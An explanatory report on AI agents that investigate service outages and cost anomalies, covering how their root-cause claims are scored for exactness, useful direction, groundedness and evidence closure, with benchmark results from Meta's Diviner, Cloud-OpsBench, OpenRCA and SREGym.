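# Checking an AI agent's root-cause claims during incident response

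## Outages, cost anomalies and the agents that investigate them

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of an online service that people must respond to. For example, a payment page stops loading, or a search that took one second now takes ten. Companies keep engineers on call around the clock to respond. Much of their work goes into finding the cause, because the component that shows the failure is often far from the one that has the fault. Many companies now give part of this work to an investigating agent, a language model that chooses and runs diagnostic queries in a loop and then reports a cause. The report contains a root-cause claim, which is a statement that a named fault in a named component produced the observed symptoms. Engineers usually receive the claim within minutes and must then decide how far to rely on it.

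A cost anomaly is spending that departs from the pattern expected for an account or service. Cloud providers charge by use, so a forgotten test system or a program stuck in a retry loop can multiply a bill while every page that customers see works normally. The first sign comes from billing data instead of failed requests, but the investigator still has to find out what changed and whether it explains the extra spending, much as in an outage.

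### One outage, from alert to review

An invented company sells train tickets online. Its website passes each purchase to a booking service, which reserves a seat in a database. At 09:10 on a Tuesday, engineers deploy a new version of the booking service, putting it into use on the live system. At 09:40, a product manager switches on a new seat map with a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new deployment. Engineers had deployed the seat map code a week earlier, but it had not been used until then.

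At 09:52, monitoring software pages the on-call engineer because 6% of purchases are failing. Normally, less than 0.5% fail.

She begins with triage, working out how bad the problem is, whom it affects, and which alerts belong together. Purchases are failing in every region. Two other alerts, for slow seat searches and database load, started within the same few minutes, so she treats all three as one incident and calls in a database specialist.

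Diagnosis is the search for the cause. It relies on telemetry, the data a system records about its own behaviour. The three main kinds are metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numbers sampled over time. In this outage, the number of open database connections began to climb at 09:41 and reached its limit at 09:50. Logs are time-stamped lines that programs write about single events, and the booking service's logs hold thousands of lines about requests that timed out while waiting for a connection. A trace follows one request through every service it touches and records the time spent in each. The trace of one failed purchase shows that it spent 29 of its 30 seconds waiting for a connection. All requests share a fixed pool of connections, and it is still unclear why every connection in it was in use.

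The 09:10 deployment seems the most likely cause, so at 10:05 the engineer starts a rollback, which returns software or configuration to an earlier version. The failures stop by 10:08 but return at 10:18. A colleague then remembers the seat map, turns its flag off and restarts the booking service. This time, purchases keep working.

A developer doesn't find the mechanism, the chain of events by which the fault produced the symptoms, until the afternoon. The seat map opened a database connection for every carriage and left it open after the customer closed the page. The rollback had seemed to work because it restarted the booking service, which emptied the connection pool. The older version also contained the seat map code, so the pool filled up again.

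The following week, the team holds a post-incident review, where it records the timeline and cause and agrees on changes, such as a cap on the connections any one feature may hold. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, notes that once service is back, teams often lack the capacity to turn what they learned into systematic improvements.

Turning off the flag was a mitigation, an action that stops or reduces the harm. Responders can mitigate an incident before or after they diagnose its cause. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that across several thousand reviewed incidents at Meta, median mitigation time varied more than tenfold, both between and within categories of cause. Responders ended some incidents by reverting a change or shifting traffic, but had to repair data or retrain a model to end others.

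A fix can stop an outage without removing its cause. In a demonstration by AWS, its agent took about four minutes to trace a burst of server errors to a recent code deployment, which had pushed a database past its write limit. The agent suggested either rolling back the deployment, which would remove the suspected cause, or switching the database to on-demand capacity. The extra capacity would stop the errors, but the new code would keep writing as much as before, which might cause a cost anomaly.

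### How an investigating agent works

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs tools to investigate anything. Tools are functions it can call to read a metric, search logs, fetch a trace or list recent deployments. A surrounding program runs each call, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step.

The process starts when an alert or support ticket reaches the agent. An alert may belong to an incident already under investigation, so the agent often does triage first. According to AWS's user guide *Autonomous incident response*, the company's agent compares the components, region and timing of each new incident with those of active investigations within a time window, typically 20 minutes. It then links the incident to an existing investigation or opens a new one. An operator can undo the link.

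In Diviner, for example, the agent that Ghosh and colleagues built for Meta, a lead agent first establishes which services the incident affects and over what period. Diviner then retrieves records of similar past incidents and a workflow, which is a diagnostic strategy that the service's owners have written for that class of incident. Diviner can draw a hypothesis from the past records but can support it only with evidence from the current incident.

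The lead agent drafts a plan from this material, giving each step a question, a target, a time window and an expected observation. For the ticket seller, one step might be to check the database metrics between 09:00 and 09:52 to see whether open connections rose before the first purchase failed. Worker agents carry out independent steps in parallel. Each gets only its own question, the relevant context and the tools it needs, and returns structured observations instead of a full transcript.

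As results come in, the lead agent marks every hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved. It can add new lines of inquiry and drop those the evidence contradicts. When it proposes a conclusion, a separate review agent compares it with the recorded evidence and turns unsupported claims into questions for another round. If the evidence is still incomplete at the deadline, responders get a partial assessment with its gaps listed. Ghosh and colleagues report a median of 7.0 minutes to a first useful hypothesis and about 15 minutes to a final conclusion.

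According to AWS, hypotheses can come from resemblance to a known failure, a metric outside its usual range, a deployment shortly before the incident, problems in neighbouring services, or resources close to their limits. AWS says that pursuing several hypotheses at once counters confirmation bias, the habit of stopping at the first fact that fits an initial theory.

Its worked example is a checkout service that slows down at peak traffic. The agent considers three causes: a configuration change 20 minutes earlier, a slow payment gateway, and a database connection pool near its limit. It rejects the configuration change because that affected only how much detail the logs contain, and the gateway because it slowed down after the checkout did. It names the pool as the root cause because the pool was at 94% of capacity, the timing matches and nothing contradicts it. Both rejections are well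 reasoned, but the conclusion is weaker because it doesn't explain why the pool filled up. The ticket seller's pool also filled up, because of a fault in the seat map.

### Agents that report and agents that act

Some agents, such as Diviner, only report. Diviner's program keeps its workers from using known tools that could change a system, and responders decide whether and how to mitigate. AWS's agent was similar at first. It could open tickets and support cases, and it wrote mitigation plans with commands and rollback steps, but the operator had to carry them out.

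That had changed by early December 2026. The agent can now alter a customer's systems, within limits the customer sets for each account and tool. AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, the target and the rollback steps, and that nothing runs until a person approves. Classmethod's hands-on account, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, quotes the AWS documentation, which says the permissions a customer grants are a "ceiling" and an operator must still approve each action when it runs.

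An approval step keeps the agent from acting alone. Whether the approver also catches a wrong diagnosis depends on what they know about the incident, and in the middle of the night they may know little beyond the agent's report.

### How far these agents have spread

According to AWS, its DevOps Agent entered public preview on 2 December 2025 and became generally available on 31 March 2026. By early December 2026, AWS had renamed it AWS Ops Agent and extended it to review code before deployment, and a version for cloud spending was in preview. AWS publishes testimonials from United Airlines and Western Governors University, which use the agent, and from T-Mobile, which describes its use as a pilot. At Property Finder, another customer, an automated process responds to an alert by diagnosing the problem, opening a ticket, sending a page and proposing a code fix, all of which AWS says takes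 14 minutes.

The subject featured prominently at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, held from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Bhat (2026), in *The re:Invent 2026 Attendee Guide*, wrote more than 4,000 words recommending sessions on agents that do reliability work. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reported from the conference that NeuBird AI had launched a product that gives an agent the role of incident commander, normally held by the person who coordinates a response. The agent brings in people when their judgement is needed. NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, said that some customers had been getting millions of alerts a day and that one ran a 900-person chat channel just to sort incidents. He was a vendor speaking to a paid media partner of the event, but his statements do explain why customers are interested.

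Large operators also build their own tools. Diviner has supported several thousand incidents at Meta, several hundred of them severe, and runs several thousand investigations a month in response to alerts. InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026) describes how Atlassian, which makes workplace software, combines telemetry with a map of its services to rank hypotheses about where a failure began. A company may not need a dedicated product. In an October post, *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source cloud software, argues that readers shopping for one probably own most of it already. According to the post, the coding agents that engineers use every day, such as Claude Code and Codex, can investigate problems in Kubernetes, a widely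 used system for running software across many machines.

Vendors chose most of these examples. The examples show that large companies use such agents on live systems, but not what share of all incidents an agent now investigates.

### A diagnosis has no test suite

A coding agent can find its mistakes fairly directly. It edits the code, runs the project's tests, reads the failures and tries again. The tests may be incomplete, but they usually exist before the agent starts, and it can run them as often as needed.

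Ghosh and colleagues point out that an incident investigator has no stable repository, no deterministic test suite and no clean collection of past tasks with known answers. The evidence changes during the incident. Two competent investigators may take different routes, and an unreliable investigation can go unnoticed if it happens to reach the right answer.

Successful mitigation doesn't replace the missing test. A working rollback suggests that the deployment was to blame, and for ten minutes the ticket seller's engineers had good reason to think so. A failed rollback is also hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues treat it as weakening the claim that the change was the *only* active mechanism, so the change could still be one fault among several.

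When an agent reports no firm conclusion, responders keep investigating. A plausible answer without support can do more harm, because it can lead them away from the actual cause and delay the mitigation. Diviner, as described in October 2026, named the exact cause in only 45% of the cases that Meta scored.

Suppose the ticket seller had used such an agent, and at 09:58 it had concluded that the 09:10 deployment exhausted the connection pool. Every fact in its report could have been accurate, including the deployment time, the full pool and the timeouts in the logs. The engineer would have rolled back the deployment, seen the failures stop and sent the database specialist away. Ten minutes later, purchases would have started failing again.

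## What it means for a diagnosis to be correct, useful or supported

A root-cause claim combines several statements, some of which can be true while others are false. The claim that the 09:10 deployment exhausted the connection pool was right that the fault was in the booking service and that the pool had run out of connections, but wrong that the deployment was the cause.

### The parts of a claim

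A complete claim names a component and a fault type, and it describes the mechanism that connects them to the symptoms. It gives an onset, the time at which the fault began to act, and a scope, meaning the services, regions and customers it affected. It also implies a counterfactual: without the fault, the symptoms would not have occurred. For the ticket seller, the parts compare like this:

| Part | What happened | The agent's claim at 09:58 |
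| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | Booking service | Booking service |
| Fault type | Database connections exhausted | Database connections exhausted |
| Mechanism | The seat map opened connections and left them open | The new version used up the connections |
| Onset | 09:40, when the flag went on | 09:10, at the deployment |
| Scope | Purchases and seat searches in every region | The same |
| Counterfactual | With the flag off, purchases would have kept working | Without the deployment, purchases would have kept working |

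The claim is right about where the trouble was and what kind it was, but wrong about which change to undo.

Some tests would not catch the mistake. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, a benchmark of 754 faults injected into two demonstration applications, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) count an answer as correct if it names the right component and fault type. Database connection exhaustion is one of their 57 fault types, so the 09:58 claim could have passed.

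An agent often gets either the component or the fault type right but not both. On OnlineBoutique, a small demonstration shop, GPT-5 (a model from August 2025) named the right component but gave the wrong fault type, or none, in about 18% of cases. Different faults in the same component can look alike from outside. On TrainTicket, a larger application with shared databases, Qwen3.5-Plus named the right fault type but the wrong component in about 15% of cases. A database failure often shows up in the logs of the services that use the database, and an agent may blame one of those services instead.

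Onset is easier to score because it is a number. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the benchmark OpenRCA supplies onset times and accepts answers within a set tolerance. The tolerance has to be smaller than the gap between the onset times that rival explanations imply. In the ticket seller's case, an agent could blame either change and still be marked correct if the tolerance were half an hour.

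Mechanism is the hardest part to establish. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) describes FORECAST, a tool for ordinary program bugs that compares passing and failing test runs. It lists the features that distinguish the two groups, in the order they occur on the way to the failure. The tool confirms by observation that each feature distinguishes the groups, but not that one feature caused the next. The paper therefore presents the chain as evidence to act on, not as proof. The 09:58 claim also leaves the causal link unconfirmed.

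A root-cause category is weaker still. RCACopilot sorts cloud incidents into such categories and writes an explanation for each. *OOM-RL II* (2026) cautions in its discussion of the system that predicting a category does not by itself identify a mechanism.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, measured how much of the mechanism agents recover. Ten combinations of agent software and model each investigated 500 injected faults. For each fault, the agent had to name the faulty service and draw the route by which the fault had spread between services. The researchers scored the links in each drawing from 0 to 1, deducting for missing and false links. No combination averaged more than 0.67, even on the cases where the agent had named the right service.

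A stronger model named the faulty service more often but was no better at explaining how the fault spread. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both from February 2026) in the same agent software raised the share of correctly named services from 79.2% to 90.0%, while the link score on correct cases went from 0.66 to 0.67.

### Exact diagnosis, useful direction and groundedness

Ghosh and colleagues evaluate Diviner at Meta against three separate standards. After responders mitigate an incident, a language model called the Agent Judge scores the saved investigation on each standard by comparing it with the reviewed outcome.

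An exact diagnosis names the specific mechanism that reviewers later confirmed. A diagnosis gets no credit if it only restates the symptoms, describes the impact or names the affected component. "The booking service has run out of database connections" would get no credit here, although it could pass in Cloud-OpsBench. "The seat map opens a connection for every carriage and never closes it" would get full credit. Accuracy figures from the two tests therefore can't be compared.

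Useful direction is a finding that narrows the search to the right subsystem or mechanism without naming the exact cause. A broad guess, such as "probably a database problem", earns no credit, and neither does ruling something out without current evidence. An agent could have earned credit at 09:58 by reporting that open connections began to climb at 09:41, half an hour after the deployment, and suggesting that responders look for something that started around 09:40. The engineer would still have had to find the flag, but she would have had a reason to look for it before trying a rollback. Ghosh and colleagues argue that refuting one explanation, or identifying the next test to run, can speed up mitigation before anyone knows the exact cause.

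Groundedness is how far an agent's claims and reasoning steps follow from valid evidence that it cites. The evidence must come from the right source and cover the right systems and period, and the query behind it must have worked. An agent loses credit for unsupported details, contradictions, repeated work, inconsistent time ranges and treating a failed query as a finding. For example, if a search of the seat map's logs times out, the agent has learned nothing about the seat map, and "no seat map errors found" would misstate the evidence. The groundedness score covers the whole investigation, so a correct final answer does not make up for unsupported steps.

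Diviner gave a useful direction in 60% of scored cases and an exact diagnosis in 45%. Its groundedness score averaged 80%, which is not the share of reports free of unsupported statements.

The same numbers show that an agent can cite its evidence well and still miss the cause. Even if every exact diagnosis had scored 100% for groundedness, the other 55% of cases would have to average about 64% to bring the overall mean to 80%, and more if the exact diagnoses scored lower. A responder who finds a report's citations sound has therefore learned something about the investigation, but not whether the conclusion is right.

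### Whether there is a root cause to find

Some safety researchers object to the idea of a root cause. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong". He argued that complex systems have many defences, so an accident happens only when several faults combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. In Cook's view, people single out one fault because of a social and cultural need to assign blame, not because they understand how the failure happened.

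John Allspaw, an engineer known for his work on web operations, applied the argument to website outages in *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012). He suggested that teams keep settling on one cause because engineers who are uncomfortable talking about mistakes want the investigation to be over, and because some failures are too complicated to hold in one's head. He added that hindsight makes this worse, because thinking "if only we had noticed" makes the cause look simpler than it was. In *How Complex Systems Fail: A WebOps Perspective*, Allspaw guessed that this part of Cook's paper would be controversial among people who run websites.

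The ticket seller's outage fits Cook's description. The seat map's code left connections open, a product manager switched the map on, nothing limited how many connections one feature could hold, and enough customers opened the map that morning to use up the connection pool. If any one of these had been absent, purchases would probably have kept working. Because this counterfactual holds for all four, it can't identify one as *the* root cause.

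The counterfactual can also be false for a real cause. If the 09:10 version had contained its own leak, purchases might have failed even with the seat map off. The seat map would still have been one of the causes.

Responders still need something to act on. Lu and colleagues point out that repairs are based on a diagnosis, so the on-call engineer needs one she can trust. At 10:05 she wants to know which cause she can remove within a few minutes, not the full history of the outage. That cause is the flag. The missing cap mattered just as much to the outage, but fixing it is work for the following week.

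Cook's objection to "root cause" is strong for attribution after an accident, which is what he wrote about. A review that stops at "the seat map had a bug" does nothing to prevent the next feature from filling the pool in the same way. During the response, "root cause" does little harm as shorthand for a cause whose removal would stop the damage, as long as nobody takes it to mean the only cause.

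The dispute also affects scoring, because someone has to decide how many causes an agent must find. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 500 injected failures. On average, the models recovered the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases but named at least one correct service in 76.0%. In more than half of cases, they named a correct service but didn't get the whole list right. Whether that counts as failure depends on what the responder needed. One correct service may be enough to start a mitigation, but wrong services on the list waste time, and missing ones may prolong the outage.

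### Where the reference answer comes from

Reviewers need a reference answer to judge whether a diagnosis is right or wrong, and for real incidents people have to work that answer out afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues assemble theirs from records that responders have reviewed. It contains the confirmed mechanism and scope of the incident and, where available, contributing factors, a timeline and the mitigation. The agent cannot see it during the investigation.

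Some incidents never get a reference. Telemetry expires, often before anyone can study it. Tools and access permissions change, so a reviewer may be unable to repeat a query that a responder ran during the incident. Some investigations end without a definite cause because the service is working again and the engineers have other work. Ghosh and colleagues leave a case unscored, counting it neither for nor against the agent, if its records can't support a causal comparison or if the saved investigation holds too little evidence to inspect.

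The 45% figure leaves out incidents that the human reviewers couldn't diagnose. This is a fair way to treat a missing answer, but it probably makes the agent look better than it is, because those incidents are likely to be harder than average.

A reference answer can also be wrong or too simple. If Allspaw is right about why teams settle on a single cause, some reviews will name the obvious bug and omit the other causes. A judge that compares an agent's fuller account with such a review may mark the account down. The judge also makes errors. Ghosh and colleagues had two experts score a sample of investigations without seeing the Agent Judge's marks, then used the differences to revise the scoring rules. They do not publish how often the experts and the judge agreed.

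Researchers who inject faults avoid much of this trouble because they know what they broke, but they still have to confirm that the fault took effect. Kubernetes repairs many problems automatically, so a fault that should stop a program from starting on one machine may only cause Kubernetes to start it on another. Wang and colleagues accepted a case only after checking that the fault was active, that the target component had failed in the expected way and that any expected wider symptoms had appeared. They discarded 46 of 800 planned faults because these produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms.

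An investigator can know the cause of an incident without knowing the route from cause to symptom. Fang and colleagues reconstruct that route by reasoning forwards from the fault they injected to its effects. Investigators of real incidents have to reason backwards from the symptoms, which several routes may fit. Lu and colleagues drew their routes from injection records and telemetry, and had two reviewers accept or reject each of the 500 routes. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59 because both reviewers accepted nearly every route and so would often have agreed by chance.

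Injected faults give clear answers but are less realistic than production incidents. An injected fault usually occurs alone, with a known start and complete records. *OOM-RL II* warns against assuming that causal claims about live production data can be as certain as those in controlled benchmarks.

### Evidence closure

A reference answer that names only the faulty component can't show how an agent arrived at its diagnosis. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) warns that such answers do not distinguish reasoning from "keyword luck". For example, an agent may name a service only because that name appears beside an error message.

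Wang and colleagues therefore also measure evidence closure, which means that an investigation has gathered every fact needed to establish its conclusion. They inject each fault into a working Kubernetes system and record what twelve diagnostic tools return. Agents later query these recordings, so they all investigate the same incident. For each case, annotators list the facts an investigation must establish, called milestones, and every recorded response that would establish each one. A logical formula specifies which combinations of milestones are sufficient, and an agent may reach them through any sequence of queries.

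One of their cases concerns the currency converter in OnlineBoutique. Other parts of the shop reach the converter through a Kubernetes Service, a fixed address that passes requests on to pods, the running copies of a program. The Service finds its pods with a selector, a rule that lists the labels a pod must carry. The selector requires `app=currencyservice` and `env=production`, but the pods lack the `env=production` label. The Service therefore finds no pods, and requests for currency conversion don't reach the converter.

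The annotators listed four milestones:

- M1: the Service has no pods behind it.
- M2: the selector requires both labels.
- M3: the pods lack `env=production`.
- M4: the application's configuration file shows the selector and the pod labels together.

The investigation is closed when it satisfies **M1 and [M4 or (M2 and M3)]**. M1 alone is not enough, because a Service can also have no pods behind it when no copies are running or the copies are failing their health checks. To confirm a mismatch, the agent has to see both sides of it, either by looking them up separately (M2 and M3) or by reading both in the configuration file (M4).

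Suppose an agent establishes M1 and M2 and then reports a selector mismatch. The answer is correct. To measure how much of the evidence it gathered, Wang and colleagues give each established milestone 1 and each missing one 0. They average the scores of items joined by "and", and take the best score among items joined by "or". M2 and M3 average 0.5, which beats the 0 for M4, so the bracket scores 0.5. Averaging that with M1 gives the result:

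[1 + max(0, (1 + 0) / 2)] / 2 = 0.75

The investigation remains open because closure is all or nothing and requires a score of 1. The agent read this rule but never looked at the labels that were supposed to satisfy it.

Agents made the same omission in real runs. In another OnlineBoutique case, an agent saw that the shipping service had no pods behind it and that its selector was `app=shipping_service`. It correctly reported a mismatch without checking the pods, whose label was `app=shippingservice`. The agent had no evidence that the pods were labelled differently, though the underscore may have looked suspicious.

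### Right answers on incomplete evidence

GPT-5 diagnosed about 68% of cases correctly on both OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket, but nearly half of those correct diagnoses lacked some of the required evidence. They made up 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases.

These figures would mean little if the annotators had overlooked other good ways to reach the answer, so Wang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen runs from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B that were correct but unclosed. In 73% of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing error log or event without tracing it back to the faulty setting or resource. In 22%, the observations still fitted more than one fault, and the agent had guessed. Only 5% had established the cause by a valid indirect route that the annotators had not listed. Crediting those runs would raise the overall closure rates by less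 than 0.02.

The test also made guessing easier than it is in practice, because agents had to choose from a list of permitted components and fault types. An agent that writes a free-form report for an on-call engineer has no such list.

Closure is a strict standard, and one can object that experienced engineers often diagnose by elimination, without inspecting the faulty setting itself. Wang and colleagues accept that an agent may reach the right answer this way. They still withhold closure because they think someone about to make a repair should first have seen what they are going to change.

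An agent can also reach closure and still give a wrong answer. The small model Qwen3-14B gathered complete evidence but drew the wrong conclusion in 21.7% of OnlineBoutique cases, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5. Checking only the final answer would not show whether an agent that failed had stopped too soon or misread what it found.

The software that runs the model also affects the quality of an investigation. Wang and colleagues tested GLM-5.1 on TrainTicket cases under different software. With a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, the model reached closure in 38% of cases and the right answer in 55%. Under Codex, closure rose to 81% and correct answers to 67%, so most of the improvement was in the evidence. Because the closure rate was 14 percentage points higher than the rate of correct answers, at least 14% of the Codex runs had complete evidence and still ended in a wrong diagnosis.

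Other benchmarks show the same kind of gap, though its size depends on the definition. In OpenRCA 2.0, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified route in only 61.5%. In about one in five of the cases where agents named a correct service, they did not establish such a route, which Fang and colleagues call an ungrounded diagnosis.

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) studies faults in data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw records into reports. In its main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the correct $127 million, and no program has reported an error. A date error several steps upstream of the dashboard has made the pipeline use the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name the exchange-rate table, but one has inspected the rates and the payments and followed the data down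 to the revenue figure, while the other has read only the dashboard figure and a build log.

Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer a lucky guess if the agent inspected less than half of the accepted evidence path. Seven commercial models averaged 48% accuracy, and on average 18% of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses by this definition. Inspecting half the path is a much looser requirement than closure, which requires every necessary fact. The grader also accepts only one path per case, so some answers counted as lucky guesses may have been based on good evidence outside that path.

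The evidence an agent fails to gather is often what an engineer needs to make the repair. In one TrainTicket run, an agent correctly reported that the login service was using the wrong database port. It had confirmed that port 34001 did not respond but had never looked up the database's actual port, 3306. An engineer with that report would know which setting to change but not what to change it to. In an OnlineBoutique run, an agent correctly blamed a slow product catalogue on an artificial delay in the code. It had not opened the code, so the engineer would still have had to find the three-second pause in the function that lists products.

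In the shipping service case, an engineer could fix the mismatch by changing either the selector or the pod labels. To choose, she needs to know what the labels are and whether anything else depends on them. If the agent correctly identified the mismatch without checking the labels, she still has to find this out. If the agent can also carry out changes, it may change the wrong one.

Lucky answers also distort a team's view of how reliable its agent is. A team that counts only correct diagnoses will give a correct guess the same weight as a completed investigation. Ghosh and colleagues add that an agent may produce a correct-looking answer because someone's conclusion leaked into its input, in which case its success is weak evidence of how it will do on a new incident.

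An agent that relies on revealing log lines will do well as long as faults produce them. In Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 89% of the medium-difficulty TrainTicket faults but none of the hard ones, where programs could appear healthy and the injected fault left no explicit clue.

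## How often agents' diagnoses are wrong

In results from October 2026, Diviner gave an exact diagnosis in 45% of scored cases and a useful direction in 60%. The cases were real incidents at Meta, and the agent had only the data Meta's systems had recorded. The other 55% weren't all false claims, because Diviner can also end with a partial assessment, and Ghosh and colleagues don't separate wrong answers from inconclusive ones. But in 40% of scored cases, responders got no useful pointer towards the fault.

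### Meta's live incidents

Diviner's success depends heavily on what went wrong:

| Cause | Exact diagnosis | Useful direction | Groundedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Traffic and scaling | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| Slow performance | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| Too little capacity or quota | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| Code deployments and defects | 40% | 54% | 67% |
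| Publishing of machine-learning models | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| Memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | 45% | 66% |
| Experiment rollouts | 25% | 36% | 62% |

The agent does best where telemetry shows the chain of events directly, as it often does for infrastructure faults. It has more trouble with outages caused by experiments, in which a company gives some users a new version of a feature and compares them with everyone else. To blame an experiment, the agent has to know who received which version and when, and then rule out coincidence. Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the weakness in the lower rows to missing data. Diagnosing a memory leak, for instance, requires resource timelines and comparisons between machines. If they are right, better records would help more in those categories than a stronger model would.

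The ticket seller's outage would probably fall near the bottom of the table, because a feature flag started it and a slow connection leak caused the damage.

The scores in the table don't average to the headline figures. No category has a groundedness score above 80%, so Diviner's overall mean could be 80% only if nearly every case were an infrastructure fault. The exact rate would then be close to 55% rather than the reported 45%. The table and the headline figures must cover different cases or weight them differently. Ghosh and colleagues also don't report how many cases are in each category, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

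They don't report how many investigations they left unscored for lack of reliable records or evidence. If one in five went unscored, the exact rate over all investigations could be anywhere from 36%, if every unscored answer was wrong, to 56%, if every one was right.

They also don't report how often Meta's engineers would have named the right cause from the same data in the same 15 minutes. A responder can therefore use the 45% figure to help judge how far to rely on the agent's report, but not whether a person would have done better. Engineers can also guess wrong, as the ticket seller's engineer did at first.

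### What tools and local knowledge add

Ghosh and colleagues ran a separate study to find out how much of Diviner's performance comes from the language model itself. They gave past incidents to Claude with only its built-in abilities, and to Claude inside Diviner, which added workflows, incident records and worker agents. Both versions received only what was known when the alert fired, without later discussion or the reviewed outcome. The researchers replayed saved tool responses where these still existed.

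Diviner's additions raised the exact-diagnosis score by 11 percentage points and cut average running time by 52%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in score is 3 to 20 points, so the real gain could be much smaller or larger. The useful-direction score rose by 5 points and the groundedness score fell by 3, but chance could explain both changes.

Even with Diviner's help, Claude scored only 30% for exact diagnosis, which puts plain Claude at about 19%. Diviner scored 31% with Codex in place of Claude, and 35% in the configuration that Meta uses in production. That configuration scored 45% on live incidents, but the two figures can't be compared directly, because the 45% is the share of investigations whose marks were high enough to count as exact, while the 35% is an average of marks on a different set of incidents. The paper doesn't name the Claude version, so we can't tell from the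 study how a model from late 2026 would do without Diviner.

Local knowledge has made an even bigger difference on OpenRCA, which tests whether a system can use recorded telemetry to identify which component failed, when and why. When OpenRCA appeared in 2025, the best system solved 11.34% of its 335 cases. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports that RCAFlow, a 2026 system that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows, solved between 34% and 47%, depending on the dataset. RCAFlow used DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, and solved only 10% to 16% without its knowledge base.

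The same paper tests the effect of knowledge more directly, using GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. One OpenRCA dataset covers two deployments of the same shop, which share a layout and a set of possible faults. The researchers let a model study its mistakes on one deployment with the correct answers in hand and write rules for telling the faults apart. They then tested GPT-5.2 on the other deployment:

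| Rules supplied to GPT-5.2 | Cases solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14.1% |
| Written by a model from the fault names and a list of metrics | 19.2% |
| Written by people with an AI assistant | 24.4% |
| Derived from mistakes on the other deployment | 35.9% |

General knowledge of the faults' names helped a little, but most of the improvement came from having worked through cases on a nearly identical system. The best version still failed on almost two thirds of the cases, even though it had been told which half-hour to examine and how many causes to find.

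Giving an agent past cases can also make its diagnoses worse. Wang and colleagues gave three models examples from earlier diagnoses in Cloud-OpsBench. On the OnlineBoutique application, all three improved, by 7 to 9 percentage points. On TrainTicket, Gemini-2.5-Flash gained 5 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 8 and Qwen3.5-27B lost 4. So an agent's record on one application is weak evidence of how it will do on another, even if the company supplies it with old incidents in the same way.

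### Injected faults, easy and hard

The full Cloud-OpsBench comparison covers eleven models, all from before late 2026. On average, they named both the right component and the right fault type in 59% of OnlineBoutique cases and 49% of TrainTicket cases. GLM-5.1 scored highest on OnlineBoutique, at 78%, and GPT-5 scored highest on TrainTicket, at 68%. GLM-5.1 scored only 53% on TrainTicket, so a team that chose its model by the OnlineBoutique ranking could have chosen badly.

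Wang and colleagues labelled each category of fault as easy, medium or hard before they tested any model. An easy fault usually leaves a direct clue. If the name of a program's image (the package Kubernetes starts it from) is wrong, for example, Kubernetes records that it couldn't fetch the image. Medium faults require an agent to combine evidence from several components. The hard group consists of performance problems and defects in application code. These are the results for four of the stronger models:

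| Model | OnlineBoutique: easy / medium / hard | TrainTicket: easy / medium / hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 87% / 67% / 45% | 88% / 89% / 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 91% / 73% / 58% | 73% / 56% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92% / 72% / 57% | 80% / 61% / 22% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 87% / 46% / 44% | 79% / 63% / 29% |

Six of the eleven models diagnosed none of the hard TrainTicket faults correctly, and the best, Qwen3.5-Plus, scored 29%. These were all performance faults, such as network delays or overloaded processors, in an application with 41 services. A delay in one service slows down the services that depend on it, which makes it hard to tell which service caused the problem. The hard OnlineBoutique cases also include code defects, which an agent can sometimes find by reading the source code.

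The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of faults. GPT-5 scored 68% overall on TrainTicket, with nearly 90% on most of the cases and zero on the remaining, harder ones. If half the cases had been that hard, it would have scored about 44%. On-call engineers probably need little help with a misspelt image name, so the incidents where they most want an agent may be harder than the benchmark's average.

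Unlike those agents, which investigated recordings, the agents in *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) worked on running systems, where they had to diagnose a failure and then repair it. Each agent attempted all 90 problems three times, both with and without noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the failure, such as a program restarting or a few lost network packets.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses, quiet system | Correct diagnoses, with noise |
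| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% |
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% |

Stratus is an agent built for reliability work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 date from February and March 2026. Noise lowered the scores of the three stronger combinations by about ten percentage points each. Production systems always have some noise, so the right-hand column is the better guide to performance in real incidents.

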